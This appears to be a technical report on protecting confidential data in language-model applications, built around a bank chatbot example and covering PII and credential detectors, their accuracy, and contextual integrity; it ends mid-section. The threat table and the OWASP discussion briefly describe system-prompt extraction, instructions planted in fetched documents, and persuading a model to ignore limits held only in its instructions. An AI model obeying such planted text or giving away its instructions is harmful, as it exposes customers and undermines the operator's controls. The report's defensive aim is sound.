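# Protecting confidential information in language-model prompts and responses, and restricting access to safety configuration

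## What is confidential in a language-model application

Language models are programs that answer or continue text, and companies build them into chatbots, search tools, writing aids and agents that carry out tasks. These applications surround the model with ordinary software, such as a login, document search, filters and a log, and confidential text moves through nearly all of it. Customers type account numbers, employees paste source code, the application adds internal documents, and the reply may repeat any of this. The application also has its own private material, which consists of its safeguards' settings and the records of what they stop. Few would dispute that customers' and employees' text needs protection, but it is less clear whether the settings also need to be secret or only protected against tampering.

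The prompt is all the text sent to the model, including instructions, retrieved documents and tool results as well as what the user typed. The response is the text the model returns.

The running example in this report is a bank's assistant. A customer opens the chat window in her bank's app, pastes her card number and complains that a shop has charged her twice. The assistant can fetch account files, and its system prompt states a limit on transfers. A system prompt is the set of developer's instructions that the model receives before the user's message and that the user normally does not see. The assistant also has a guardrail that stops some requests and records them. A guardrail is a check outside the main model that inspects prompts or responses and allows, changes or blocks them. OWASP's *LLM07:2025 System Prompt Leakage*, guidance from an open software security project, contains a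 similar example, in which a banking chatbot's system prompt gives a transaction limit of $5,000 a day and a loan ceiling of $10,000.

### The path of one request

Anyone holding the customer's unlocked phone can read her message. Encryption hides it from the networks between the phone and the bank's gateway, the server that checks her login and forwards the message. The gateway decrypts the message, which contains her card number and complaint, and links it to her identity. The engineers who run the gateway can read all three, as can any monitoring tool that copies its traffic.

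The input guardrail comes next. NVIDIA's *Guardrail Types*, part of the documentation for the NeMo Guardrails software library, lists five places for such checks: before the model, on retrieved documents, across the turns of a conversation, around tool calls, and after the model. A check before the model can mask the card number by redaction or pseudonymisation. Redaction removes or covers the confidential part and leaves the rest, while pseudonymisation replaces the confidential part with a stand-in that anyone who holds the mapping can reverse. Either way, the guardrail has to receive the unmasked number first. NVIDIA's *Guardrails Sequence Diagrams* shows input and output checks that themselves call a language model. If another company hosts that model, the card number leaves the bank before it is masked.

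The application then searches the bank's files and copies relevant passages into the prompt, such as the customer's recent transactions, the refund policy, and perhaps a note from the fraud team about the shop. The prompt now contains text that the customer did not write and may have no right to see. The search program can read whatever its own account can open, which may be far more than one customer's file.

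The model receives everything together, including the system prompt. If the bank runs the model on its own machines, only its own administrators could read the text. If it rents the model, the provider's systems process the whole prompt in readable form, and the contract determines how long the provider keeps the text and which of its staff may look at it.

The model may call a tool, in this example a program that opens the account file or starts a refund. The call includes values from the conversation, which the tool's operator can read. The result is then added to the prompt, which goes to the model's host. An output guardrail checks the finished response and can remove confidential data before the customer receives it. NVIDIA describes input and output checks as the most common, so many applications probably check retrieved files and tool results less closely.

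The application's log can hold every item mentioned so far in one place for months, where developers, support staff, auditors and the security team can read it. Lawyers may also gain access later. Law360's *App Says Ex-Engineer Stole Secrets, Used AI To Plan Move* reports that Dorsia, a hospitality platform, alleged in a New York court that a former engineer had used a company-paid account with the chatbot Claude to plan his move to a rival, and had ignored the chatbot's warnings about taking confidential information with him. The company could hardly have described these alleged warnings without some access to the conversation.

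Suppose the bank's customer asks the assistant to send $8,000 to her sister. The guardrail blocks the request and stores a violation record, which lists the triggered rule and often includes her text, a score and her identity.

### Two assets and who might wrongly obtain them

One asset to protect is the content that passes through the application. Much of it is personal data, meaning information that identifies a person or relates to an identifiable one. Some of it is trade secrets or credentials, such as the passwords, access keys and tokens that grant entry to a system. Other content is confidential only because of where it came from. If a bank customer mentions in a complaint that she missed a double charge because she was in hospital, it is proper for the complaints desk to know this but not for the marketing department. Under contextual integrity, a theory of privacy, a flow of information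 is proper when it fits the norms of the setting in which the person shared it.

The other asset is the safety configuration, the settings that control how safeguards behave. It covers rules, word lists, thresholds, exceptions, approval settings and the safety instructions in the system prompt. NVIDIA's *Architecture Overview* describes how the library loads a configuration, evaluates each message against it, and returns either an approved response or a safe alternative the developer set in advance. The rules are therefore in files that some employees can open, and any user can observe their effects. Violation records belong with the configuration because they show which rules fire and when. They also contain customers' text, so one stolen record can expose both assets.

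| Who | Content of prompts and responses | Safety configuration and violation records |
|---|---|---|
| Another user | Receives someone else's chat or file through a bug, or through a search that ignores permissions | Coaxes the system prompt out of the assistant, or infers rules from its refusals |
| Outside attacker | Steals logs or accounts, or plants instructions in a document that the assistant will fetch | Learns the limits and plans requests around them |
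| Employee | Reads logs without a work reason | Looks up who triggered which rule, or passes the rules on |
| Model provider | Receives the prompt and may store or review it | Receives the system prompt with each request, and the rules too if it hosts the guardrail |
| Another customer on shared hardware | Picks up hints about the text from timing | Picks up hints about the system prompt in the same way |

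Some of these have already happened. In *Chat First, Worry Later*, Nirschl, Glas and colleagues (2026) recount that in 2023, without any attack, a flaw in an open-source library that OpenAI used exposed chat titles, names and banking details to other active ChatGPT users. They also note that OpenAI reserves the right to review prompts for breaches of its rules and uses conversations to train its models, although its business plans exclude customers' data from training by default and let customers adjust how long OpenAI keeps it. Whether the provider belongs in the table therefore depends largely on which plan a bank buys.

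Providers serve many companies from the same machines, and the time a machine takes to answer can depend on what it has just processed for someone else. This timing is a side channel, an unintended source of information about hidden data, and so is message size. System-prompt extraction, which means recovering all or part of a hidden system prompt from a model's responses, requires no special position on the network.

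*Practical Secrets Extraction against Black-box LLMs* (2026) describes how models can also reproduce passages of their training data, including access keys that programmers left in public code. This is a different problem, because the text comes from the trained model and not from a live request.

### Reading, changing and permission

Confidentiality concerns who can read information, while integrity concerns who can change it. An outsider who reads the bank's transfer limit violates confidentiality, while an employee who quietly raises it from $5,000 to $50,000 violates integrity. The employee's change would violate integrity even if the bank printed the limit in its brochure.

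Confidentiality matters most for the card number but probably least for the transfer limit. OWASP warns that an attacker who learns the limit from the system prompt may get around it, but also advises developers not to treat the system prompt as a secret or a security control. The risk of disclosure depends on what enforces the limit. If only the model's instructions prevent a large transfer, knowing them helps an attacker persuade the model to ignore them. If the payment system refuses every transfer above $5,000 regardless of what the model requests, knowing the limit is of little use to a thief. OWASP therefore recommends enforcing such controls in deterministic, auditable software outside the model. A fraud filter's threshold is a harder case, because a thief who knows it can stay just below it.

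Government guidance on this subject is still in preparation. The US standards agency NIST plans sets of security controls for different kinds of AI system, to protect confidentiality, integrity and availability (whether authorised people can use a system when they need it). NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, whose title uses the US government's new official term for AI, lists configuration settings among the components to protect and language-model assistants among the uses to cover. As of its October 2026 update, the project had published a concept paper and an outline for predictive systems, but no finished set of controls for language models.

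Access control determines which person or program may perform which action on which resource. It protects both confidentiality and integrity. RAND's *Access Controls* divides the process into identifying the user, verifying their identity (authentication), and authorising or refusing the request. Permissions can depend on a person's role in the organisation, or on attributes of the user, the resource and the environment. The recommendations RAND relays include denying access by default, checking permission on every request, and least privilege, which gives each person or program only the permissions its task needs. At the bank, least privilege would let the assistant's search program open only this customer's file. A support agent could read the complaint with the card number masked. A developer might be able to read the guardrail's rules but need a colleague in compliance to change them.

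### How often employees paste confidential text

The table above lists people who obtain information they should not have. Much confidential text also leaks when employees who are allowed to read it paste it into an outside chatbot for work. *SafeGPT* (Desai, Tang and colleagues, 2026) treats this as a separate threat from attack and gives the example of an engineer who copies an error message into a chatbot without noticing that it contains a live access key.

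In the best-known case, Samsung banned staff from using ChatGPT and similar tools in May 2023 after discovering that employees had uploaded sensitive code. According to Bloomberg Law's *Samsung Bans Staff’s AI Use After Spotting ChatGPT Data Leak* (2023), the company worried that the data was stored on external servers, where it would be difficult to retrieve or delete, and that other users might see it. Fortune (2023) reported that Samsung gave no specifics about the leak in its internal memo but threatened offenders with dismissal.

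In University of Melbourne and KPMG's *Trust, attitudes and use of AI* (2025), 48% of employees who use AI at work said they had uploaded company information, such as financial, sales or customer data, to a public AI tool; 34% did so sometimes or more often. The survey covered over 48,000 people in 47 countries between November 2024 and January 2025, according to Melbourne Business School's *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge* (2025). Of the figures on how common this practice is, this one has the least commercial interest behind it, although KPMG sells advice on AI governance. The answers are self-reported and, the report suggests, understate the problem, but "company information" need not be secret.

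The same survey found such conduct most common where employees said their employer had banned generative AI (67%), and least common where there was no policy (33%). The report suggests that bans may not work. This may be true, but the comparison is weaker evidence than it appears because, where AI is banned, it includes only employees who are already breaking that rule and leaves out those who obey it.

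Most other figures come from companies that sell protection against this kind of sharing, and they measure different things. LayerX, a security vendor, says that 77% of employees paste sensitive company data into generative AI tools, and the OECD's *Widespread Corporate Data Leaks via ChatGPT Use by Employees* (2025) repeats the claim. KRDO reports an estimate from Cyberhaven, a monitoring firm, that roughly 11% of what employees paste is sensitive. These two figures neither confirm nor contradict each other, because the first is a share of employees and the second is a share of pasted material. A survey by the non-profit National Cybersecurity Alliance and the vendor CybSafe, summarised by ASIS International, is closer to the Melbourne result. In it, 43% said they share sensitive workplace information with AI tools without their employer's knowledge.

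Counting secrets in real conversations avoids the weakness of self-reports, but a raw count of matches overstates how many secrets users disclose. *WildCode Revisited* (2025) searched a collection of coding conversations with chatbots for text that resembled an access key and found matches in 1,380 conversations. A classifier discarded the placeholders and the researchers read the rest, which left 111 conversations containing a real secret. Users had supplied the secret in 84 of these, but those 84 conversations contained only 34 distinct keys because some people pasted the same key repeatedly.

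Precision is the share of flagged items that were flagged correctly. Based on the drop from 1,380 to 111, the initial search had a precision of about 8%, or somewhat higher if the classifier threw out some real keys. Recall is the share of items needing a flag that got one. It can't be computed for this search because the number of keys that matched no pattern is unknown.

Desai and colleagues tested their guardrail on synthetic business prompts, and their published rates fit a set of 50 prompts, 22 unsafe and 28 harmless. The guardrail flagged 37, of which 15 were unsafe, for a precision of 15/37, or 40.5%. It missed seven unsafe prompts, for a recall of 15/22, or 68.2%. F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, is 50.8%. The paper's headline figures of 92% precision and 87% recall are much better, but they don't match the results for any of its three test sets. In daily use, the 22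 false alarms might matter as much as the seven misses, because the guardrail interfered with more than three quarters of the harmless prompts.

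## Finding personal data and credentials in text

A guardrail has to find the customer's card number before it can mask it. A detector is a program that marks the parts of a text that appear to be personal data or credentials. The simplest detectors look for a fixed format, such as sixteen digits in a row. Others compare the text with a stored list, measure how random a string looks, or use a trained model that also uses the surrounding words. Products often combine several methods, because a card number, a customer's name and an access key have little in common.

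### Patterns and checksums

A pattern describes the format of a value, including its length, its permitted characters and sometimes what must come before or after it. Programmers usually write patterns as regular expressions, a compact notation for text formats. A pattern for card numbers might accept any run of 14 to 19 digits, but it would also flag order numbers and parcel-tracking codes.

A detector can rule out most of these false alarms by checking a card number's last digit, which the issuer calculates from the others using the Luhn formula. Starting from the right, the detector doubles every second digit and subtracts 9 from any result above 9. It then adds these results to the remaining digits, and the number passes if the total is a multiple of 10.

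Visa gives developers the number 4111 1111 1111 1111 for testing payment software. Doubling every second digit from the right turns the 4 into 8 and seven of the 1s into 2s. The other eight 1s stay as they are. The total is 8 + 14 + 8 = 30, so the number passes. If someone mistypes the last digit as 2, the total is 31 and the number fails.

The formula was designed to catch typing mistakes, and it catches every error in a single digit and nearly every swap of two neighbouring digits. It is less reliable for detecting card numbers in text. For any first 15 digits, exactly one final digit passes, so one in ten random 16-digit numbers will pass. Passing also doesn't show that a card exists, since Visa's test number passes but belongs to nobody.

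Microsoft's *Credit card number* describes how a rule in Purview, the company's data-protection product, handles both problems. The rule ignores reserved test numbers. It treats a number that passes the Luhn check as a low-confidence match, and raises the confidence to high if an expiry date or a keyword such as "security code" appears within 300 characters. The keywords include "transaction" and "reference number", which probably come up in most conversations with a bank. In the bank's assistant, requiring high confidence might therefore exclude very few of the numbers that pass the Luhn check.

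Companies that issue credentials can make them easier to find. *Behind GitHub's new authentication token formats* (2021) describes how GitHub, which hosts software code, gave its tokens a recognisable prefix, which it expected to cut false alarms to 0.5%. GitHub also used the last six characters for a 32-bit checksum, which a random string passes about once in 4.3 billion tries, compared with once in ten for the Luhn formula. Passwords that people make up have neither a prefix nor a checksum.

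A badly written pattern can miss a credential even when the credential has a fixed format. Mishra (2026), in *Boundary-Mutation Testing for Pattern-Based Secret Detection*, generated credentials from each rule's own pattern and placed them where programmers actually put them, such as in quoted assignments, function calls and configuration files. The main scanner in the study, which Mishra wrote, detected at least 99.8% of them in ten settings but only 52% when the credential ended in a hyphen. Some patterns require a "word boundary" at the end, meaning a point where a letter or digit meets some other character, and a hyphen followed by a quotation mark does not form one. Few real keys end in a hyphen (one in 64 for one common format), so the scanner would miss a much smaller share in practice. The scanner's own tests had not revealed the fault, and Mishra's first repair broke two rules on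 a case they had previously handled. Gitleaks, a widely used scanner, had an unrelated defect that affected six of the nine credential types it could detect.

Pattern scanners have varied widely in accuracy when tested on real code. *A Comparative Study of Software Secrets Reporting by Secret Detection Tools* (2023) tested nine of them and found a precision of 75% for GitHub's scanner, 46% for Gitleaks and under 7% for five others. GitHub's scanner had a recall of only 6%, because a scanner that looks for a few distinctive formats is usually right about what it flags but misses everything else. *You Have Been LaTeXpOsEd* (2025) cites a manual analysis that traced false alarms mainly to overly general patterns and poor randomness tests, and misses to faulty patterns, missing rules and file types that the tools skipped. A false alarm in code annoys a programmer, but in a chat it would interrupt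 or alter a customer's message.

### Lists and fingerprints of known text

A pattern can't distinguish a customer named Morgan from the brand of car, but the bank can check names against its customer list. Purview's exact data match flags only values that appear in a reference table the organisation has uploaded, according to Microsoft's *Implement Exact Data Match for precise matching*. If the bank uploads its card numbers, a shop's order number no longer triggers an alert just because it passes the Luhn check. But the detector misses anything outside the table, including a card from another bank or an account opened since the last upload.

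Such a table is extremely confidential, so Microsoft's *Hash and upload the sensitive information source table* has the organisation hash the values before uploading them. A hash is a short code computed from a text. The same text always gives the same code, so the detector can compare codes without storing the values. Recovering the text from its code is meant to be impractical.

Comparing hashes of whole documents finds only exact copies. If an employee pastes two paragraphs from a merger plan into a chatbot, the pasted text has a completely different hash from the plan. Schleimer, Wilkerson and Aiken solved this in *Winnowing* (2003) by hashing many short pieces of a document and storing a selection of the hashes as its fingerprint.

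The paper's example starts with "A do run run run, a do run run". The program removes spaces, punctuation and capitals, which leaves 21 letters, and cuts these into 17 overlapping five-letter pieces (adoru, dorun, orunr and so on). It hashes each piece to a number. Storing every number would take more room than the document, so the program keeps only the smallest number in each group of four neighbouring numbers. The groups overlap and often share the same smallest number, so it stores only five of the 17.

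The selection does not depend on a passage's position in the document, so a copied passage produces some of the same numbers wherever someone pastes it. If each piece has k characters and each group has w numbers, any shared passage of at least w + k − 1 characters always produces a match, while the method ignores anything shorter than k. With k = 5 and w = 4, eight shared letters are enough, so at a bank where half the documents contain the word "customer", the detector would match many unrelated documents. With k = 40 and w = 61, it would always catch 100 characters of copied text and would ignore common phrases.

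Fingerprinting would not catch a paraphrase. If an employee rewrites the merger plan so that no run of 40 characters survives, the two versions share no fingerprints, even though the confidential content is unchanged. This matters more for language models than for the student plagiarism that Schleimer and colleagues had in mind, because a model normally paraphrases a document when asked to summarise it.

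Microsoft uses fingerprints mainly to recognise forms. The bank could upload a blank loan application, and Purview would then recognise completed ones. An administrator sets how much of the text must match, from 30% to 90%. A higher setting gives fewer false alarms but misses more forms. The feature can't examine password-protected files or files that contain only images. Microsoft also says it won't detect documents that lack part of the form's text. This seems to conflict with partial matching, so it is unclear whether half a form pasted into a chatbot would trigger an alert.

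### Measuring randomness

An access key may have no fixed format, and nobody may have put it on a list. But software usually generates keys at random, and random strings look different from words. Shannon entropy measures this. If p is the share of a string that one particular character makes up, the entropy in bits per character is

H = −Σ p log₂ p

where the sum runs over all the different characters in the string. A string that repeats one character has an entropy of 0, and a string of 16 different characters has an entropy of 4. Visa's test number, with its fifteen 1s, comes to 0.34.

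*SecretSifter* (2026), a scanner for web traffic, has a default entropy threshold of 3.5 bits per character. A string made only of digits cannot reach this, because ten different digits allow at most log₂ 10, or 3.32. A string of 11 characters or fewer cannot reach it either, because its maximum is log₂ 11, or 3.46, so the scanner misses every password that short. Lowering the threshold would not help much, because ordinary words can have the same entropy as passwords. For example, "password" and "transfer" both have an entropy of 2.75.

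Strings above the threshold are often harmless. *Secrets That Survive Everything* (2026), which examined credentials exposed in live websites, lists three kinds that look as random as keys: file names containing hashes, images encoded as text, and compressed program code. A random string next to a name such as "apiKey" is much more likely to be a real credential than the same string alone. *SecretSifter* also uses nearby text. It has 134 rules for distinctive formats and 52 that fire only when the name of the company that issued the key appears near the value.

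### How Privacy Filter labels text

Requiring a nearby keyword is a crude way to use context. A trained classifier can use the whole sentence. In April 2026, OpenAI released one called Privacy Filter, which anyone can download and adapt (OpenAI, 2026). It is small enough to run on a laptop or in a web browser, and OpenAI stressed that text can therefore stay on the user's machine until the filter has masked it.

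Privacy Filter divides text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. OpenAI first trained it to generate text, then replaced the part that predicts the next token with one that labels every token in the existing text. OpenAI also let the model use the words after a token, not just those before it. The training data mixed public and synthetic text, and a larger OpenAI model supplied labels where the public text lacked them.

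The filter looks for eight categories: people's names, addresses, email addresses, phone numbers, web addresses, dates, account numbers and secrets, which include passwords and access keys. The categories apply only to private information, so a public official's office address should not count. Each category has four labels, which mark a token as the beginning, middle or end of an item, or as a complete item. One more label marks tokens that are not confidential. The model calculates a score at every token for each of the 33 labels (8 × 4 + 1).

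Choosing the highest-scoring label for each token separately can produce an invalid sequence. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the text contains the name "Ben Morgan". The model gives "Ben" a probability of 0.6 for beginning a name and 0.4 for being a complete name. It gives "Morgan" 0.5 for being a complete name, 0.45 for ending one and 0.05 for not being confidential. The top choices are "beginning" and then "complete name", but a name that has begun must continue or end before another can start. The decoder, the program's final step, therefore scores only valid sequences. "Beginning, end" scores 0.6 × 0.45 = 0.27, "complete, complete" scores 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.20, and "complete, not confidential" scores 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.02. The decoder chooses the first and marks "Ben Morgan" as one name.

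For 20 tokens there are about 10³⁰ possible sequences, far too many to score one at a time. The decoder instead uses the Viterbi algorithm, which moves through the text and keeps, for each label, only the best legal sequence that ends with that label at the current token. The decoder also adds scores for particular transitions, such as starting an item or continuing one, and users can adjust these scores. Making it easier to start and continue an item increases recall and masks more text, while making it harder increases precision.

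### What OpenAI's tests found

de Bourcy, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues (2026), in *Model Card for OpenAI Privacy Filter*, report the company's own evaluation. On PII-Masking-300k, a large synthetic collection in six European languages, the filter had a precision of 0.940 and a recall of 0.980, for an F1 of 0.960. These figures count tokens. If the filter must mark the exact start and end of each item, F1 falls to 0.926.

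The model card also gives a corrected F1 of 0.974, but this corrects only for apparent false positives. The researchers excluded about 10,000 items that the filter had flagged and the dataset had not labelled, after another OpenAI model judged that they were personal data. They tried the same procedure on labelled items that the filter had missed, but abandoned it because the model agreed with human reviewers only 85% of the time. The uncorrected 0.960 is therefore more reliable. In an outside test on 2,000 examples from the same collection, Uppala (2026, *OpenAI Privacy Filter*) found that the filter had a lower F1 of 0.855 for exact items. That was still about twice the score of Presidio, Microsoft's open-source detector, which combines patterns with a name recogniser.

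OpenAI tested the filter's detection of credentials on CredData, a collection of code files that contain real keys and lookalikes. Recall was 0.965 and precision 0.747, so the filter found nearly all the secret text, but about a quarter of what it marked was not secret. Its F1 for exact items was only 0.617, because it often marked part of a key or a little too much. A key with one token left unmasked is probably useless to a thief, but a password with most of its characters unmasked may still be useful.

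### Missing clues

The high scores depend heavily on nearby words. OpenAI's researchers wrote short English examples in which a phrase such as "This is my home landline number" came before the value, and others that consisted of the value alone. The filter's overall recall was 0.863 with the phrase and 0.584 without it.

| Category | Recall with a clue before the value | Recall with no clue |
|---|---|---|
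| Email address | 1.000 | 0.962 |
| Person's name | 0.994 | 0.885 |
| Web address | 0.942 | 0.835 |
| Account number | 1.000 | 0.797 |
| Secret | 0.708 | 0.361 |
| Phone number | 0.919 | 0.318 |
| Date | 0.894 | 0.220 |
| Address | 0.414 | 0.214 |
| All categories | 0.863 | 0.584 |

A detector can recognize an email address almost entirely by its format, but it needs a clue in the surrounding text to tell whether a date is a birthday or a delivery slot. The clue's position also mattered, with recall at 0.705 when the clue came after the value. The result for secrets is much worse than the 0.965 on CredData. In program code, a key usually appears next to a variable name that describes it, which might explain much of the difference.

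Chat messages often lack the context that identifies a value. If the assistant asks the customer which card she means and she replies with only the number, a filter that receives only her latest message gets the number without the question that identifies it as a card number. The bank could pass the filter the previous turn as well. It could also run a Luhn check, which needs no context, alongside the classifier.

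Passing the filter a longer conversation helps only up to a point. OpenAI's researchers tested examples in which a user says that a code word will stand for an account number, then gives the number much later. Recall fell as the distance between the two grew. The researchers suspect that the training data contained too few such cases, but the filter's design also sets a limit. It accepts 128,000 tokens at once, but in each of its eight layers a token can draw on only 128 tokens to either side. A clue more than 8 × 128 = 1,024 tokens from the number therefore cannot affect how the model scores it.

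Unusual formatting also lowered recall, to 0.631 for values with odd spacing and 0.674 for digits spelled out as words, which is how a customer might dictate a phone number.

### When the test and the detector define personal data differently

Privacy Filter's token F1 was only 0.545 on SPY, a synthetic collection of legal questions and medical consultations. F1 rose to 0.879 after further training on 1% of SPY's training examples, and to 0.962 after training on 10%. These scores may not mean that the original filter was bad at finding personal data in medical text and quickly improved.

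That is only part of the explanation, because SPY uses a narrower definition of personal data, labelling only information about the person asking the question. Suppose a patient called Anna writes that Dr Lee treated her brother Tom. Privacy Filter marks all three names, as its own definitions require, but Lee and Tom count as false alarms under SPY's labels. SPY also contains unusual kinds of account number, which the filter tends to miss.

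The separate figures fit this account. Before the extra training, recall was 0.795 but precision was only 0.414. With perfect precision and the same recall, F1 would have been 0.886, so most of the shortfall came from flagging too much. The model card doesn't report how many of the false alarms were other people's names and how many were plain mistakes. Either way, some of the later improvement came from learning to ignore names that many organisations would want masked. A hospital that copied this training would get a filter that leaves Tom's name in the text.

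The improvement may also be hard to repeat with other models. Uppala trained XLM-RoBERTa, an older multilingual model, on SPY's medical half and reached an F1 of only 0.477, even with all 3,592 training examples. This doesn't contradict OpenAI's result, because Uppala counted matching items while OpenAI counted tokens, and the two models differ in many ways. But it suggests that a bank should measure the improvement on its own data before relying on it.

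Definitions probably also explain part of a disagreement about how well the filter handles different languages. OpenAI's synthetic tests gave F1 scores of 0.895 for Russian and 0.878 for Arabic. Uppala tested it on names from general texts such as encyclopedias and found scores of 0.027 for Ukrainian and 0.038 for Persian, which use the same scripts as Russian and Arabic. Many people named in encyclopedias are public figures, whom the filter is supposed to ignore, which is probably part of why it scored only 0.397 on these texts even in English. But English still scored far higher than Ukrainian, and Uppala thinks uneven training data is the most likely cause. Both sets of results show that performance can vary by language, so a bank with Ukrainian customers would need to run its own test.

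### A test across 25 languages

Most collections for testing detectors cover few languages and few kinds of data. *REDACT* (Vats, Agrawal and colleagues, June 2026) introduces a synthetic collection that covers 25 languages and 51 types of personal data, from names and passport numbers to religion and union membership. Its 13,427 records include emails, chats, support tickets and computer logs. The researchers ran five detectors on a sample of 1,000 records and counted a match whenever a detector marked any part of an item and gave it the right type.

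| Detector | F1 |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.636 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.597 |
| OpenAI Privacy Filter | 0.512 |
| GLiNER | 0.320 |
| Presidio | 0.195 |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4.1 are general language models that followed written instructions, and GLiNER is a small model that looks for the types of item the user names. Newer language models may well do better than 0.636. The ranking again depends partly on definitions, because Privacy Filter has eight categories and can't label a word as revealing someone's religion.

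Presidio, the detector that relies most on rules, was weakest on the most sensitive information. Vats and colleagues' high-sensitivity group included health, religion, sexual orientation, criminal offences and dates of birth. Presidio's recall was 0.07 for this group and 0.23 for low-sensitivity items such as cities and job titles. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4.1 had the highest recall on the high-sensitivity group, at 0.77 and 0.74. A sentence like "She was diagnosed with asthma" has no fixed format for a pattern to match, but a language model can recognise its meaning. The researchers caution that synthetic text may state such facts more plainly than real people do, and their annotators disagreed fairly often about which group an item belonged to.

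Presidio was also weak on incomplete items. It found 23% of items written out in full, but only 2% of partial ones, such as initials or the last four digits of a number, and 7% of obscured ones. The low rate for obscured items is less serious than it looks, because REDACT counts placeholders such as "[NAME]" as obscured items, and missing a placeholder exposes nobody. Missing the last four digits of a card number is worse, since support staff sometimes use them to confirm a caller's identity.

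Rules are still useful for finding card numbers with a valid check digit, because they are cheap to run and predictable. A language model costs more to run for every message, and if another company hosts it, the bank has to send that company the confidential text. The bank could reasonably use rules for numbers and keys with a known format, and a model for names, addresses and health information.

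### Rare secrets and false alarms

None of these scores shows how many alerts will be wrong in daily use, because that depends on the base rate, which is how common personal data and credentials are in the text being checked. Test collections contain far more of them than ordinary conversation does, so precision measured on those collections tends to be too high.

Suppose employees at the bank send 1,000,000 prompts, and 2% of them, or 20,000, contain a secret. Suppose also that the detector has a recall of 96.5%, the figure Privacy Filter achieved on code, applied here to whole prompts for simplicity, and that it wrongly flags 1% of harmless prompts. It would catch 19,300 of the prompts that contain secrets and miss 700. It would also flag 9,800 of the 980,000 harmless prompts, so about a third of its 29,100 alerts would be false.

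In general, if b is the base rate, r the recall and f the false-alarm rate among harmless prompts,

precision = rb / (rb + f(1 − b))

If only 0.2% of prompts contained a secret, the same detector would catch 1,930 of them and raise 9,980 false alarms, so about 84% of its alerts would be wrong. The detector would work as well as before, but it would have fewer secrets to find among almost the same number of harmless prompts.

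The bank can reduce false alarms by raising the threshold, the score needed to trigger an alert, but the detector will then miss more secrets. The next table uses the original base rate of 2%. The middle row repeats the example, and the recall and false-alarm rates in the other two rows are invented to show the tradeoff.

| Threshold | Recall | False-alarm rate | Secrets caught | Secrets missed | False alarms | Share of alerts that are wrong |
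|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 90% | 0.2% | 18,000 | 2,000 | 1,960 | 10% |
| Medium | 96.5% | 1% | 19,300 | 700 | 9,800 | 34% |
| Low | 99% | 4% | 19,800 | 200 | 39,200 | 66% |

Moving from the high threshold to the medium one catches 1,300 more secrets but adds 7,840 false alarms, or about six for each extra secret. Moving from medium to low catches another 500 but adds 29,400 false alarms, or about 59 for each. Whether the extra detections justify the false alarms depends on what the guardrail does with an alert. If it only masks the suspicious string and lets the prompt continue, the bank might accept 59 needless masks to protect one live access key. If it blocks the whole prompt or sends every alert to an analyst, the low threshold would probably do more harm than good.

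## Judging information that is confidential only in context

Detectors that look for account numbers, passwords or customers' names would not flag the sentence "We'd go to 40 if they keep the Ohio branches open" at any threshold, because it contains none of these. But if a bank is bidding for a smaller rival and 40 means $40 million, the sentence reveals the bank's negotiating position. Merger plans also have no fixed format. One could appear in a slide, an email thread or a single line of text that someone wants checked for grammar.

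Text can reveal a diagnosis without stating it. If a customer's transactions include a payment to an oncology clinic every three weeks, a reader can guess that she has cancer, although each line is an ordinary payment. *PIMENTO* (Sadia, Chen and Roy Chowdhury, 2026) points out that confidential information can run across several sentences, be paraphrased, or emerge only when someone combines facts that are harmless separately. *Governing Enterprise AI Traffic at Scale* (2026), which describes a payments company's gateway, notes that whether a date or number is confidential can depend on the sentence around it. Yet most commercial detection relies on regular expressions or keywords, according to *Your Sensitive Data Has Left the Chat* (Davis, 2026).

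### Five parts of an information flow

Nissenbaum (2004) introduced contextual integrity in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* to explain why people object to surveillance in public places, even though the cameras record nothing secret. Under this theory, people can share a great deal without losing privacy, as long as each flow of information suits its setting. For example, a patient who describes her symptoms to a doctor gives up no privacy, because patients are expected to share that information with their doctors.

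*Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain* (Nissenbaum, 2019) describes each flow of information by five parameters: the sender, the recipient, the subject (the person the information is about), the type of information, and the transmission principle. The transmission principle is the condition under which the information passes, such as the subject's consent, a promise of confidence, a legal duty or a sale.

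The table applies these parameters to the customer's remark that she missed the double charge because she was in hospital.

| Parameter | To the complaints desk | To the marketing department |
|---|---|---|
| Sender | The customer, through the assistant | The complaints desk |
| Recipient | An employee handling her complaint | An employee planning a sales campaign |
| Subject | The customer | The customer |
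| Type of information | A hospital stay | A hospital stay |
| Transmission principle | She offers it in confidence to support her complaint | The desk passes it on without her knowledge |
| Does it fit the norms? | Yes | No |

The sentence about the hospital is the same in both columns, so a detector that receives only the sentence cannot be right about both. Changing one parameter can also change whether a flow is proper. For example, the second flow could be proper if the customer had agreed to let the marketing department use the information to offer her health insurance.

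Knowing the recipient's job is also not enough to decide whether to share information. *A Generative Model of Contextual Integrity* (2026) includes test scenarios in which the role of the person asking would justify receiving the information in another setting, but not in the current one. An employee who sells the bank's life insurance may need to know about a hospital stay when the customer applies for cover, but has no reason to learn of it from her dispute with a shop.

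Nissenbaum argues that a description that leaves out a parameter is ambiguous, and cites two large surveys in which people interpreted such descriptions differently. The rule "support staff may see health information" is ambiguous because it omits whose information it is, who supplied it and on what condition. Five parameters may still be too few, and Nissenbaum is increasingly persuaded by a colleague's proposal to add a sixth, the use of the information. This would cover a complaints handler who properly learns of the hospital stay and then brings it up when the customer applies for a loan.

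Nissenbaum's theory favours established norms by default but allows people to challenge them. The test is how well a norm serves the interests of those affected, wider ethical and political values, and the purpose of the context. Medical confidentiality passes partly because patients who fear disclosure may lie to their doctors or stay away. Nissenbaum accepts that many norms may have become established because they suited powerful people. So a bank that has always passed complaint details to its sales staff could not defend the practice just by saying that everyone there is used to it.

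The bank holds the clinic payments legitimately, but they can also reveal medical facts about the customer. Nissenbaum discusses a similar case, in which the retailer Target worked out from purchases which of its customers were pregnant. She argues that the norms for medical facts still apply when a company infers them, and may even justify tighter limits on the original data. Companies often assume instead that if they may hold the purchases, they may also hold whatever the purchases reveal. By Nissenbaum's reasoning, the assistant may list the clinic payments when the customer asks for her statement, but it should not tell branch staff that she probably has cancer.

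Contextual integrity is a theory of personal information, so it doesn't directly cover business secrets such as a merger plan. Researchers extend it to these secrets by taking the norms from contracts and company rules. Business secrets may be easier to judge in practice, because the bank can decide on its own who may know about the merger, whereas the norms for customers' personal information also depend on what the customers consider proper.

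### Giving the detector a written policy

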